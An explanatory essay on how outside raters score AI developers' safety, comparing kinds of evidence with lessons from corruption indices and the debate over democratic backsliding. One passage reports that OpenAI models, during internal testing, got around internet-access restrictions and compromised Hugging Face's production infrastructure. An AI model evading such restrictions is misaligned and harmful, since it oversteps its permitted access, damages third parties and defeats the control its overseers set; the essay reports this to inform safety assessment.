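# Perception-Based and Behavior-Based Indicators for Rating AI Developers' Safety

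## What a safety rating measures and what kinds of evidence it uses

A safety rating of an AI developer is a score or grade that an outside organization gives a company for how well it handles the dangers of its technology. The rated companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Raters base the score on indicators, which are single items of evidence, such as whether a company publishes test results. Some indicators record what people think of a company, while others record what it promises, what it has done, or what resulted from its actions. Most ratings mix these kinds of evidence, and a company can do well on one kind and badly on another, so readers can't tell from the final grade alone what it was given for.

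### Why anyone rates AI developers

AI companies do most of their safety work out of public view, including deciding which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test, and whether a worrying result should delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, describes the details of this work as largely opaque to the users, insurers, investors and policymakers affected by it. It also argues that a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less, so if customers can't tell the two apart, the careful company gains nothing from the extra spending.

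Different people want a summary for different reasons. Investors have a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's share sale of November 19, 2026 at more than $81 billion. Lawmakers have started to rely on companies' own safety policies, so someone has to read those policies closely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy. The paper also cites research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects whom they can hire, which gives staff and job applicants some leverage.

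The main raters look at quite different things:

- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains letter grades for nine companies from a panel of seven experts.
- SaferAI, the research nonprofit behind the paper by Stelling and colleagues, scores what companies promise in their published safety policies.
- Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch, which he last updated in September 2025, evaluates how companies work to avert catastrophic risks.
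- Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers how much developers disclose.
- *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) contains scores for 16 companies on 30 indicators, drawn from pledges to the US government.
- Researchers at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 against a set of high-priority risk-management practices.

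Corporate buyers also read these scores, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns them that the grades do not certify how safely a given model will perform in production.

### Four kinds of indicator

A perception-based indicator records what people believe or judge about a developer. The term comes from research on corruption. *Close but no Cigar* (Heywood and Rose, 2014), a review of ways to measure corruption, separates perception-based measures from other kinds. The best-known perception-based measure, the Corruption Perceptions Index, draws mainly on the views of business leaders and country experts and does not count prosecutions. An example in AI is a statement criticizing Anthropic's risk-taking, released the day before the company's share sale by the Center for AI Safety, which also publishes the newsletter by Hiscott and Hendrycks. More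 than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. The signatures are good evidence of what the signatories think. The signatories may well have good grounds for their criticism, but readers would have to examine those grounds to learn what Anthropic did.

A commitment-based indicator records what a developer says it will do. The usual source is a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies and limits severe risks from its models. Companies use various names for it, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". Its core is a set of if-then rules that require the company to have a matching safeguard in place if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other typical contents, including conditions for halting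 development and timetables for testing.

A behavior-based indicator records what a developer has done, such as testing a model before release. The usual source is a system card (also called a model card), which a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A framework also describes testing, but it sets out what the company commits to do in the future. Stelling and colleagues left system cards out of their scoring partly because a card may record what a company did once, for one model, with no promise to do it again. A company may also fail to do what its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

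An outcome indicator records the results of a developer's conduct, such as how its models behave in tests or what harm they cause. Test scores are the easiest outcomes to compare, but they depend heavily on the test. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under standard use, but every model did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Actual harm matters more but is harder to count. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it probably understates harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

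### Who produced the record, and who checked it

Much of the evidence for behavior-based indicators comes from the company being rated. For all four kinds of evidence, it therefore also matters who produced the record (the company, the rater or an independent party) and whether anyone has checked it. A self-report is evidence that the rated company supplies and no outsider has checked. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it depends on self-reports, writing that it "must assume official reports are truthful".

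| Kind of indicator | Record from the company | Record from the rater | Record from an independent party | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Its own survey of staff on safety culture | A panelist's impression of the company | A poll of outside researchers | Repeat the survey; compare opinions with conduct |
| Commitment-based | Its safety framework | Notes on what the framework promises | A government's list of companies that signed a pledge | Read the text; keep old versions |
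| Behavior-based | A system card listing the tests it ran | A search for published test reports | A tester's own account of the work | Inspect contracts and logs; interview staff |
| Outcome | Its own results on a safety test | The rater's tests of the released model | A court finding or accident investigation | Repeat the test; re-examine the incident |

The last column helps explain why ratings often rely on promises and published documents. Anyone with a browser can confirm that a promise exists, but few outsiders have the access needed to confirm what happened inside a company. Raters who insist on evidence that readers can verify therefore tend to use the public material. That choice is defensible, but it substitutes what is easiest to check for what people want to know. The Future of Life Institute itself concluded in 2026 that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for actual safety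 practice.

Checks also vary in how much assurance they provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, the inspector relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest level it could rule out serious deception by the company.

### One claim in five forms

A safety rating might assess whether a company has outsiders test its models before release. If a survey finds that researchers regard the company as open to outside testing, that finding measures the company's reputation. Some respondents may have done the testing themselves, and others may all have read the same headline.

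Suppose instead that the company promises in its safety framework to bring in outside testers. A reader can confirm the wording of the promise in minutes, but the models it covers may not exist yet.

The claim becomes a self-report once the company says it has done the testing. The Future of Life Institute collected such statements from system cards and a questionnaire for its 2026 grades. OpenAI named Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies as testers of its model GPT-5.5. It said the longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks, and that the outside tests finished only after broad use of the model inside the company. In Meta's entry, the outside tests were complete before broad internal use. The Chinese company Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such tests. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral,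 the Institute found no public mention of outside tests, which could mean that no testing took place or that nobody announced it. A yes-or-no indicator would omit most of this detail and would probably give these three companies the same score as Z.ai, even though Z.ai answered the question.

A company's claim that outsiders tested its model needs confirmation from someone other than the company. The tester is the obvious source, but often can't speak freely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results fall under nondisclosure agreements or need its approval, and Google DeepMind said that it has the final say on what its model cards include about outside tests. A tester's account that the company has reviewed is still decent evidence that the testing took place, but it is much weaker evidence that no embarrassing findings were removed. Confirming that the testing took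 place also doesn't show how good it was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little consensus on how much access testers should have or how companies should disclose and act on results, and cites studies suggesting that tests of a model's outputs alone miss risks.

Finally, the claim can show up in later results. Brundage and colleagues describe an encouraging case in which British and American government testers found safety problems and the developers fixed them before release. Results can also expose a danger that the indicator never covered. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that during internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An indicator about testing before public release reveals little about this danger, because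 the accident happened during OpenAI's own testing.

### A company's conduct and its model's behavior

That accident resulted from OpenAI's conduct, and it was also something the models did. Ratings often conflate a company's conduct with its models' behavior, but either can be good when the other is bad. Tests miss things, so a careful company can still release a flawed model. A careless company can release a polite model, perhaps because it copied a well-behaved competitor or because nobody has seriously attacked the model yet.

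Alibaba Cloud's grades from the Future of Life Institute show that a developer's safety testing and its models' test results can lead to different ratings. The panel gave the company an F for risk assessment, the domain that covers the tests a developer runs or commissions. It gave the company a C- for current harms, the third-best grade in that domain (shared with Z.ai), partly because its models did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would have formed a very different picture of the company. The F doesn't prove carelessness, though, because Alibaba Cloud may test more than it publishes.

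Differences in company size also make outcomes harder to compare. A company with a billion users will receive more complaints and lawsuits than one with a million, even if both take the same care. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organization by one component tested in isolation. They say that risk arises from software, computing hardware and management practices together, and that a model can do harm even if it is never released to the public.

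Whether a model's behavior or its developer's habits should count for more depends on who uses the rating. A hospital choosing a chatbot mostly needs to know how that chatbot behaves. A legislator worried about models that don't exist yet can't examine their behavior and has to rely on the company's habits.

### Where an expert panel fits

Grades from an expert panel that reviews a file of documents don't fit into any one of the four kinds of evidence. For the Future of Life Institute's Index, staff compile system cards, policies, benchmark scores, news reports and the companies' questionnaire answers, and reviewers use that file to assign letter grades with no fixed weights. The grades are opinions, so they are perception-based in form. But the reviewers base them on the promises, self-reports and outcomes in the file, which makes the grades better informed than a survey of people relying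 on memory and reputation.

A mixture like this can go wrong if the file is false or incomplete, in which case even an excellent judge will grade it wrongly, or if the file is fine but the people summarizing it make a mistake. The Index has a small error of the second kind. Its written findings describe OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its outside tests relate to internal use, but the file has that entry for Meta too.

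Checklists also require judgment. Stelling and colleagues score each item of a framework from 0 to 100%, and they admit that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. But they give the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a reader who disagrees can change a score and recalculate the result. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace how each reviewer got from the evidence to a grade.

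### Validity, criterion, halo effect and rank correlation

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A score can be reliable, meaning repeatable, without being valid. If a rater scored companies by the number of pages in their safety documents, two people counting would get the same answer each time, but the score would measure the documents' length, not safety. Heywood and Rose make this criticism of corruption indices, arguing that perceptions may track something real and stable that isn't corruption.

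To find out whether a rating is valid, a researcher needs a criterion, which is an independent measure of what the rating is supposed to capture. For a driving test, the criterion might be how many crashes each new driver has over the next five years. AI raters have no comparable criterion because the events they worry about most are catastrophes, and it would be unacceptable to wait for enough of them to test the ratings statistically.

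The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression of someone to influence judgments on separate points. A panelist who admires a company's research, for example, may read its vague whistleblowing policy generously, so six seemingly separate grades may depend a good deal on one overall impression. Anthropic led five of the six domains in the 2026 Index. It may be better in those domains, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern, and the grades alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

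A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that says how far two rankings of the same companies agree. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders come out near 0. The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between each company's two ranks and computes

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of companies and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

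Five companies have both an overall score from Stelling and colleagues and an overall grade from the Future of Life Institute. Both raters put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They disagree only about third and fourth place. Stelling and colleagues score Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind (21% against 20%), while the Institute grades Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.9 (Σd² = 2, so 1 − 12/120).

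This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those would agree at least this well with any given ranking, so chance alone would produce this much agreement about one time in 24. The raters also aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for one of its six domains and drew on SaferAI's evidence there. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish that the ratings are valid, because two raters who read the same company documents can agree and both be wrong about the company.

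## Corruption perceptions compared with missing money and reported bribes

Researchers who rate countries on corruption face much the same difficulty as those who rate AI companies on safety, because officials who steal or take bribes hide it. They have therefore relied heavily on what experts and businesspeople believe about corruption. A few have also measured the corruption itself, by digging up roads or by asking tens of thousands of people whether they had been victims of it. Their results are some of the best evidence on how closely people's opinions about hidden conduct match the conduct itself.

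### What goes into the two main indices

The campaign group Transparency International has published the Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995, and it now covers 182 countries and territories. Each country's score combines at least three of 13 surveys and assessments of expert and business opinion, according to *The ABCs of the CPI*. The sources for the *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* include ratings from commercial risk analysts and assessments by development banks.

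The World Bank's Control of Corruption indicator works in a similar way. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) describes it as one of six indicators that combine perceptions from 35 data sources. It covers small bribes, large-scale corruption and "state capture", in which private interests use the state for their own benefit. Some of its sources are household surveys, but experts and businesspeople supply most of the opinions.

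The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, allocates some of its grants by countries' corruption scores (Gutmann, Padovano and Voigt 2019, *Perception vs. Experience*). *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?* (Razafindrakoto and Roubaud 2006) gives three reasons why people came to accept such indices: the sources agree with one another, the scores correlate with things like growth and investment, and influential institutions use them. The paper argues that none of this establishes a link between the scores and the real level of corruption. Establishing that link requires a separate measure of corruption.

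### Missing money in village roads

Benjamin Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, compared villagers' suspicions of corruption with physical evidence. In 477 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, local committees were building gravel roads with government money, typically about $8,800 per project. Each committee had to report the price and quantity of every material and type of labor it paid for. After construction, Olken's engineers dug ten 40-centimeter-square holes at random points in each road and measured the rock, sand and gravel in them. Other surveyors collected local prices and wages. Even honest projects lose some material, such as sand that blows off the truck, so Olken also built four test roads to measure normal losses of material.

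He then calculated "missing expenditures" for each village as

ln(cost the village reported) − ln(cost Olken estimated),

which is roughly the share of the money that he couldn't account for. The average was 0.24.

Interviewers also asked 3,691 villagers how likely it was that someone had diverted money from the road project. About 64% answered "none". Olken counted the other 36% as suspecting some corruption. He included the 9% who didn't answer, because many of them seemed uncomfortable saying there was corruption.

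Villagers in places with more missing money were slightly more suspicious. A 10% increase in missing expenditures (from 0.24 to 0.264) was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in the chance that a villager suspected corruption, or 0.8% relative to the base of 36%. If the relationship holds over a wider range, doubling the missing money would add only about three percentage points.

Noise in the engineers' measurements could make the link this weak even if villagers were well informed. But when Olken split each road's samples and price quotations into two groups and used one to correct for errors in the other, the estimate rose only from 0.109 to 0.128, so this kind of noise isn't the main explanation. The link also held up when he controlled for how corrupt each person thought the village head, the village parliament and other officials were, so villagers knew something specific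 about the road and weren't just repeating a general opinion of their leaders.

Villagers missed most of the theft because officials hid it by overstating the quantity of materials used in the road rather than the price. Villagers know what gravel costs, but even a trained engineer can't tell how much of it is in a road without careful measurement. Suspicion rose clearly with inflated prices but had only a weak, statistically insignificant link to inflated quantities. On average, almost all of the missing money came from inflated quantities, while reported prices were very close to market prices. Olken suggests that officials may have deliberately stolen in a way their neighbors couldn't detect. The pattern fits that explanation well, although he had no direct evidence of what the officials were thinking.

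Suspicion also depended on who was answering. Among people in the same village judging the same road, men and better-educated people reported more corruption, and relatives of the project's head reported less. People with 1% more years of schooling were about 0.2% more likely to report corruption, while a 1% increase in missing money went with a 0.08% increase in that likelihood.

Olken found that some biases remain even when individual answers are averaged across a village. He compared villages with no ethnic diversity to the most diverse village in the sample, where two randomly chosen residents had a 51% chance of belonging to different ethnic groups. Perceived corruption was 0.65 to 1 standard deviations higher in the diverse village, while missing expenditures were about 0.73 standard deviations lower. A researcher with only the opinion survey would have concluded that diversity is associated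 with more corruption, as earlier studies comparing countries had.

Olken's explanation is that mistrust makes people both more suspicious and more watchful. In the more diverse villages, 36% of residents said they trusted their neighbors, compared with 52% elsewhere, and attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money was 22% higher. If he is right, suspicion reduced theft. He calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since the comparison depends on the few dozen villages (9%) that had more than minimal diversity.

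### An audit that worked and that opinion would have missed

The road villages were also part of a randomized experiment in 608 villages, described in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), that tested ways to reduce theft. Before construction began, randomly selected villages learned that government auditors would inspect their project. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to essentially 100%. The auditors came and read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The audits cut missing expenditures by about eight percentage points.

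In other villages he tried to strengthen residents' own oversight. His team handed out hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings, in some places with anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither version had much average effect on the missing money.

Even in the audited villages, Olken couldn't account for almost 20% of spending. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which would not have been enough to prove a crime. Project officials' relatives also got more of the paid jobs in audited villages, which Olken takes as a sign that one form of corruption may replace another.

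In the 2009 paper, Olken asked what he would have concluded if he had measured only opinions. The audits reduced missing expenditures by about 0.3 standard deviations, but their effect on perceived corruption was much smaller and mostly insignificant. This makes sense, since the audits mainly reduced inflated quantities, which villagers couldn't detect. The invitations and comment forms were associated with higher perceived corruption, significantly so in some versions of the analysis, perhaps because they spread information about it. An evaluator who relied on the survey would have seen little benefit from the reform that worked, and might have concluded that inviting people to meetings made corruption worse.

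### Experts and residents in eight African countries

A defender of the international indices could reply that professionals would judge corruption better than villagers do. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2010) tested this in *Are International Databases on Corruption Reliable?* Between 2001 and 2003, more than 35,000 adults in the main cities of eight African countries answered surveys on whether they had been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud then asked about 350 researchers, development workers, senior officials, politicians and other specialists to guess what percentage of residents had said yes. Because both groups worked from the same question, differences in wording or definition can't explain a gap between the specialists' guesses and the survey results.

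The gap was large. On average, 13% of residents reported being victims and the experts guessed 52%. About 94% of the experts guessed too high. The French working paper of 2006 breaks the figures down by country:

| Country | Residents reporting corruption | Experts' average guess | Rank by residents' reports | Rank by experts' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 16.5% | 58.2% | 1 | 2 |
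| Madagascar | 16.3% | 54.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% | 3 | 8 |
| Senegal | 10.8% | 50.8% | 4 | 6 |
| Mali | 10.1% | 49.1% | 5 | 7 |
| Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% | 6 | 1 |
| Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% | 7 | 4 |
| Niger | 8.2% | 53.4% | 8 | 5 |

The experts overestimated corruption more in some countries than in others, which distorted their ranking. They ranked Togo as the most corrupt country and Burkina Faso as the least, though Burkina Faso's residents reported nearly the most corruption. The Spearman rank correlation between the experts' and residents' rankings is 0.07 (Σd² = 78), so the experts' ranking barely helps predict the residents' ranking.

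The experts did agree with the World Bank's indicator, with a correlation of 0.67 once both scales run in the same direction. The indicator had no significant correlation with what residents reported. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud suggest that the experts may have known the published ratings, or that everyone may share the same general image of each country. In either case, the agreement is poor evidence that the experts or the indicator are right about bribes.

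Togo is a plausible example of a halo effect working against a country. Its government was authoritarian, and Razafindrakoto and Roubaud suspect that this biased the experts' view of everyday bribery. Residents don't seem to have hidden bribes out of fear, since they were willing to criticize the government. Fewer than 10% said that democracy worked well in Togo, compared with an average of 61% across the region. Apparently the residents, unlike the experts, distinguished between a bad political system and everyday bribery.

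The experts' errors also varied with their politics. Those who wanted a smaller role for the state in the economy overestimated corruption by about 6 percentage points more than the others, and those who thought the country had too many civil servants did so by about 7 points more. The average error was 39 points, so ideology explains only a small part of it. Experts from rich and poor countries did not differ significantly. Specialists in governance were about 6 points more accurate, but people who said they knew the country well were about 6 points less accurate.

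Mistaken beliefs about local culture also seem to have contributed to the overestimates. The experts guessed that 32% of residents considered it acceptable for an official to take a bribe, when only about 5% did. Experts who were more wrong about this also tended to overestimate corruption more.

Eight countries are too few to settle how well experts rank countries by corruption. The ordinary correlation between guesses and reports was −0.13, but by the standard approximation its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.76 to 0.63, so the experts' ranking could still be fairly useful. Victim rates ranged only from 8% to 17%, so the sample had no very clean or very corrupt countries, which would have been easier to tell apart. The surveys also cover only small bribes, and Razafindrakoto and Roubaud accept that their results don't directly refute the World Bank's indicator, which covers other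 forms of corruption too.

### Wealth, growth and the halo criticism

*What Do Corruption Indices Measure?* (Donchev and Ujhelyi, 2013) covers many more countries, using the International Crime Victims Survey, which asks people whether any official asked for or expected a bribe from them in the past year. In the 2000 round, the share answering yes ranged from 0.1% in the United Kingdom to 36% in Uganda. Taken alone, this share predicts the World Bank's indicator well, but most of the relationship disappears once the researchers control for national income, religion, legal tradition and several other characteristics. Even at the upper end of their 95% confidence interval, a 10-percentage-point increase in this share would raise perceived corruption by little more than a fifth of a standard deviation. They got similar results when they replaced household reports with firms' estimates of the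 bribes that businesses like theirs pay.

Latvia and Ukraine, for example, had almost identical rates of reported bribery, but the World Bank's indicator ranked Latvia 15 places cleaner. Donchev and Ujhelyi attribute most of the difference to Latvia being richer, more Protestant and less dependent on exports of natural resources. They also find that perceptions respond to the total number of corrupt acts as well as to the share of people affected, which makes large countries look more corrupt.

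This can happen even when raters are rational. As Donchev and Ujhelyi explain, a rational person with little direct information about a country should use its wealth and institutions as clues. The resulting score therefore partly measures wealth and institutions. A poor country that reduced corruption in its customs service could still look corrupt for as long as it stayed poor.

The indices may be more accurate than these results suggest. If large-scale corruption, which household surveys miss, is more common in poor countries, then controlling for income removes some of the real corruption that the experts correctly noticed. Donchev and Ujhelyi avoid this problem by assuming that each country has a single underlying level of corruption. It is fair to test the indices under this assumption, since they depend on it, but the assumption may well be false. The results are therefore a stronger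 reason to doubt that the indices track bribery than to doubt that they track corruption in general.

Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank made the halo criticism in *Growth and Governance* (2007), an article about the World Bank's governance indicators. They argued that people credit a country with good government when its economy is doing well. If so, a study could find that good government goes with growth only because growth improves a government's reputation.

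Gutmann and colleagues later found a similar pattern in answers from 184,018 people in 109 countries. Each person had reported both their opinion of corruption and their own experience of bribery, so the researchers could compare the two directly. People in richer and faster-growing countries perceived less corruption than their experience would predict. But personal experience also had a clear effect on perceptions, so the opinions did carry some information about bribery. The respondents were members of the public, and the experts behind the indices may be better or worse at ignoring rapid economic growth.

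### The case for perception data

Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who worked on the World Bank's indicators, replied to their critics in 2007. According to Donchev and Ujhelyi's summary, they argued that the indicators are unlikely to favor the views of business or reflect the raters' politics. They had some evidence about politics from 2004, when they compared several organizations' ratings with a survey of firms and checked whether the differences depended on a government being left-wing or right-wing. They concluded that only the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, systematically favored right-wing governments, and that its bias was small.

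Razafindrakoto and Roubaud call this test relevant and reassuring but don't think it settles the matter. Businesspeople may share the experts' political leanings, in which case comparing the two groups would hide the bias. The test also left out all eight African countries.

The 2007 reply also relied on the broad agreement between different kinds of sources. Hawken and Munck (2011), in *Does the Evaluator Make a Difference?*, object that this confuses reliability with validity, and show that the agreement is weaker than it sounds. In a comparison of 23 corruption measures, experts at commercial risk agencies were the strictest raters, while experts at development banks and the general public were the most lenient. The largest gap between two types of rater was 14.7% of the scale, whereas differences of 1.5 to 3% would be normal for subjective ratings. A rater who is equally strict with every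 country does not distort a ranking, but these raters' strictness varied between countries. Commercial experts, for example, were relatively lenient toward Western Europe and relatively harsh on the former Soviet countries. A country's score can therefore depend on which types of rater covered it.

Comparing perceptions with experience gives better evidence for the defense. In *Do corruption measures have a perception problem?*, Charron (2015) surveyed 85,000 people in 24 European countries. He found that reported experience of corruption, citizens' perceptions and experts' perceptions matched very closely, and that outside factors had little influence on perceptions. Gutmann and colleagues criticize him for not accounting for whether respondents had dealt with public authorities, since people who haven't had no chance to be asked for a bribe. They criticize Donchev and Ujhelyi for the same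 omission, so the objection doesn't favor either side.

The European and African results may both be right. Donchev and Ujhelyi find that the indices are better at telling apart countries with little corruption than countries with a lot. Experts may also have better information about Europe, where more journalists, courts and researchers are at work.

Surveys of experience also have weaknesses. They record bribes that citizens pay to police officers, but not rigged defense contracts or illegal donations to parties. People may also be afraid to answer, or unwilling to admit to a crime. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud tried to reduce this problem by asking whether people had been "victims" of corruption, which doesn't require anyone to confess.

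*'Fear of the State' in governance surveys?* (Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2019) tests whether fear affects people's answers by comparing surveys by government statistical offices in eight African countries with surveys by Afrobarometer, an independent research network. Across more than 20 similar questions, people did not systematically give the government's interviewers more favorable answers. This is reassuring, but two of the three researchers were defending a method they had used themselves, and the questions covered opinions on matters such as democracy and trust, not bribes people had paid. Other researchers have found signs of self-censorship in Zimbabwe and China.

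Finally, reputation matters whether or not it is accurate. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud accept that perceived corruption can affect a country's stability as much as actual corruption does. An investor who wants to know whether other investors will pull out should look at perceptions.

### What carries over to AI companies

The corruption research suggests that informed observers can tell very different cases apart but are bad at ranking similar ones and slow to notice improvement. A survey of AI researchers could probably identify a company that does almost no safety testing. It would be much less reliable for judging which of two companies with large safety teams is more careful, which is the comparison many readers want.

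The problem of prices and quantities also applies to AI developers. Anyone can check a published safety framework, like the price of gravel, but the effort testers put into finding dangerous abilities is harder to check, like the quantity. A company that wants to save money without hurting its reputation therefore has a reason to spend less on testing, which makes a good reputation weakest as evidence about testing.

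Halo effects are also likely. Raters could judge a fast-growing AI company to be safer than it is, just as people seem to judge fast-growing countries to be less corrupt than they are. Raters also have political views about AI, for instance on whether companies should slow down or release their models for anyone to download, and these views could bias their ratings. Political scientists disagree about whether expert ratings of democracy are biased in a similar way.

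The audit experiment supports inspections, but its eight-percentage-point effect can't be applied to AI. The Indonesian auditors could compare receipts with a physical road, and the villagers who heard the results lived near the officials. AI auditors have no equally settled standard for how much testing is enough. It still seems likely that AI inspections can change conduct if they are certain to happen and their results are public, even when prosecution is rare, and that opinion surveys might not detect the change.

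The biggest difference is that corruption produces things researchers can count, such as missing money and the bribes that millions of people have been asked to pay. A company that skips a safety test may cause no visible harm for years, and its customers have no way of knowing that it skipped the test. Employees are the closest equivalent to the African households, but there are far fewer of them and they depend on the company for their pay. The Future of Life Institute's index also covers nine companies instead of 182 countries, which is too few to statistically separate the effect of good conduct from the effects of size, wealth and fame.

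The Institute's reviewers have an advantage over the African experts because they grade from a file of evidence, while the experts had to guess from what they already knew. But much of that file comes from the companies. Olken also had documents from the village committees, and every committee's accounts added up to the full amount it had received, so he found the missing money only by digging up the roads.

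## The dispute over democratic decline: expert ratings against countable events

Ratings of democracy raise the same problem as corruption indices, but political scientists also dispute the countable facts, not just the experts' opinions. Several widely used ratings, which depend heavily on expert judgment, have fallen in recent years, a trend known as democratic "backsliding". Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little decline when they looked at things anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections. In 2024 the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* published their article with replies, some from people who produce the ratings.

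### Falling ratings and flat counts

V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, relies on about 4,200 country experts, who score specific matters such as media bias or vote buying rather than democracy as a whole. Their scales include a written description of each level. Freedom House, an American advocacy organization, gives each country 0 to 4 points on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties. Average scores from both have fallen modestly. V-Dem has also made the more dramatic claim that the average citizen's level of democracy in 2022 was back where it stood in 1986. That figure weights countries by population, so India alone accounts for more than a sixth of the weight.

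Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, call an indicator objective if qualified experts with the same information would reach the same answer. On indicators that roughly meet this standard, they found that:

- Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s.
- Winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk.
- Leaders ran up against a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They made a serious attempt to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend.
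- Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but murders of journalists have declined since about 2008.

They also averaged 12 indicators into an index, which has generally kept rising slowly since 2000. When they weighted countries by population, the index began falling around 2018, but that decline depends heavily on India and China.

One explanation they offer is that experts have become gloomier. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are stricter than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If all the experts read the same alarming news and become stricter together, then

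change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias,

and the scores alone can't separate the two terms. Such a drift in standards need not be careless. Phones and social media expose abuses that nobody would have reported in 1995, and experts may simply expect more of a democracy than they used to. Little and Meng show that the press and academics used terms like "democratic backsliding" far more in the 2010s. This fits their explanation, although coverage would also grow if democracy were really getting worse.

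The other explanation is that leaders have moved to subtler methods, such as putting loyalists in charge of election bodies instead of banning opposition parties. Little and Meng doubt that this explains everything. If leaders had become better at using these methods to stay in power, they should be winning more often, and they aren't. This is a good argument, but Little and Meng acknowledge a gap in it: if leaders have also become less popular, they could be cheating more without winning more often. They know of no evidence that this has happened.

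### What the counts leave out

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied on behalf of V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argue that elected leaders now typically weaken democracy by gradually gaining power at the expense of courts, the press and civil society. An index made mostly of election results and written rules captures little of this.

They also object that many of the indicators reach their maximum too easily. One rates the competitiveness of legislative elections on seven levels. In the bottom five, the opposition has no seats, and a country reaches the top level once its largest party holds less than 75% of the seats. A government could close newspapers for years without losing a point. China gets a perfect score on Little and Meng's index from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because the index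 has only four indicators for China and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey gets its highest score in 1980, the year its army staged a coup.

Little and Meng respond that they had warned readers to use the index only to follow the global average, not to score individual countries. This is a fair defense against random errors, which tend to cancel out in an average. But a low maximum hides decline in every country that has reached it, and averaging doesn't correct for that.

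Missing data may also hide decline. Knutsen and colleagues find that countries tend to lack data on these indicators when their V-Dem scores are falling, so the averages omit some of the worst cases. Because this finding relies on V-Dem's scores, it won't persuade someone who doubts them.

In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House's research director, Gorokhovskaia, replies that the organization's scores for elections have barely changed since 2005 and that the decline comes mainly from civil liberties, above all freedom of expression. She also shows how badly a count of murdered journalists can mislead. Russia had 31 such murders before 2010 and six afterwards, which looks like progress, but independent Russian media now exist only abroad. Nicaragua has had two since 1993 and had two journalists in prison when she wrote. Those counts leave out the government's actions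 in 2021, when it oversaw the closure of 20 news outlets and seized newspapers' ink and paper.

Freedom House's experts and the counts agree on elections. This is some evidence that the experts have not become more pessimistic in general, because pessimistic experts would presumably lower their election ratings too. But experts have more room for judgment on press freedom than on election results, so a change in mood would probably affect their press freedom ratings first.

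### Looking for gloom among the experts

If shared pessimism among experts were lowering V-Dem's scores, the scores should fall in nearly every country. Knutsen and colleagues found clear declines in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022, clear improvements in 11, and no clear change in more than 100. These results count against the simplest version of Little and Meng's idea, a bias that lowers every country's score equally. Experts could still have become harsher only toward countries that were already getting negative news coverage.

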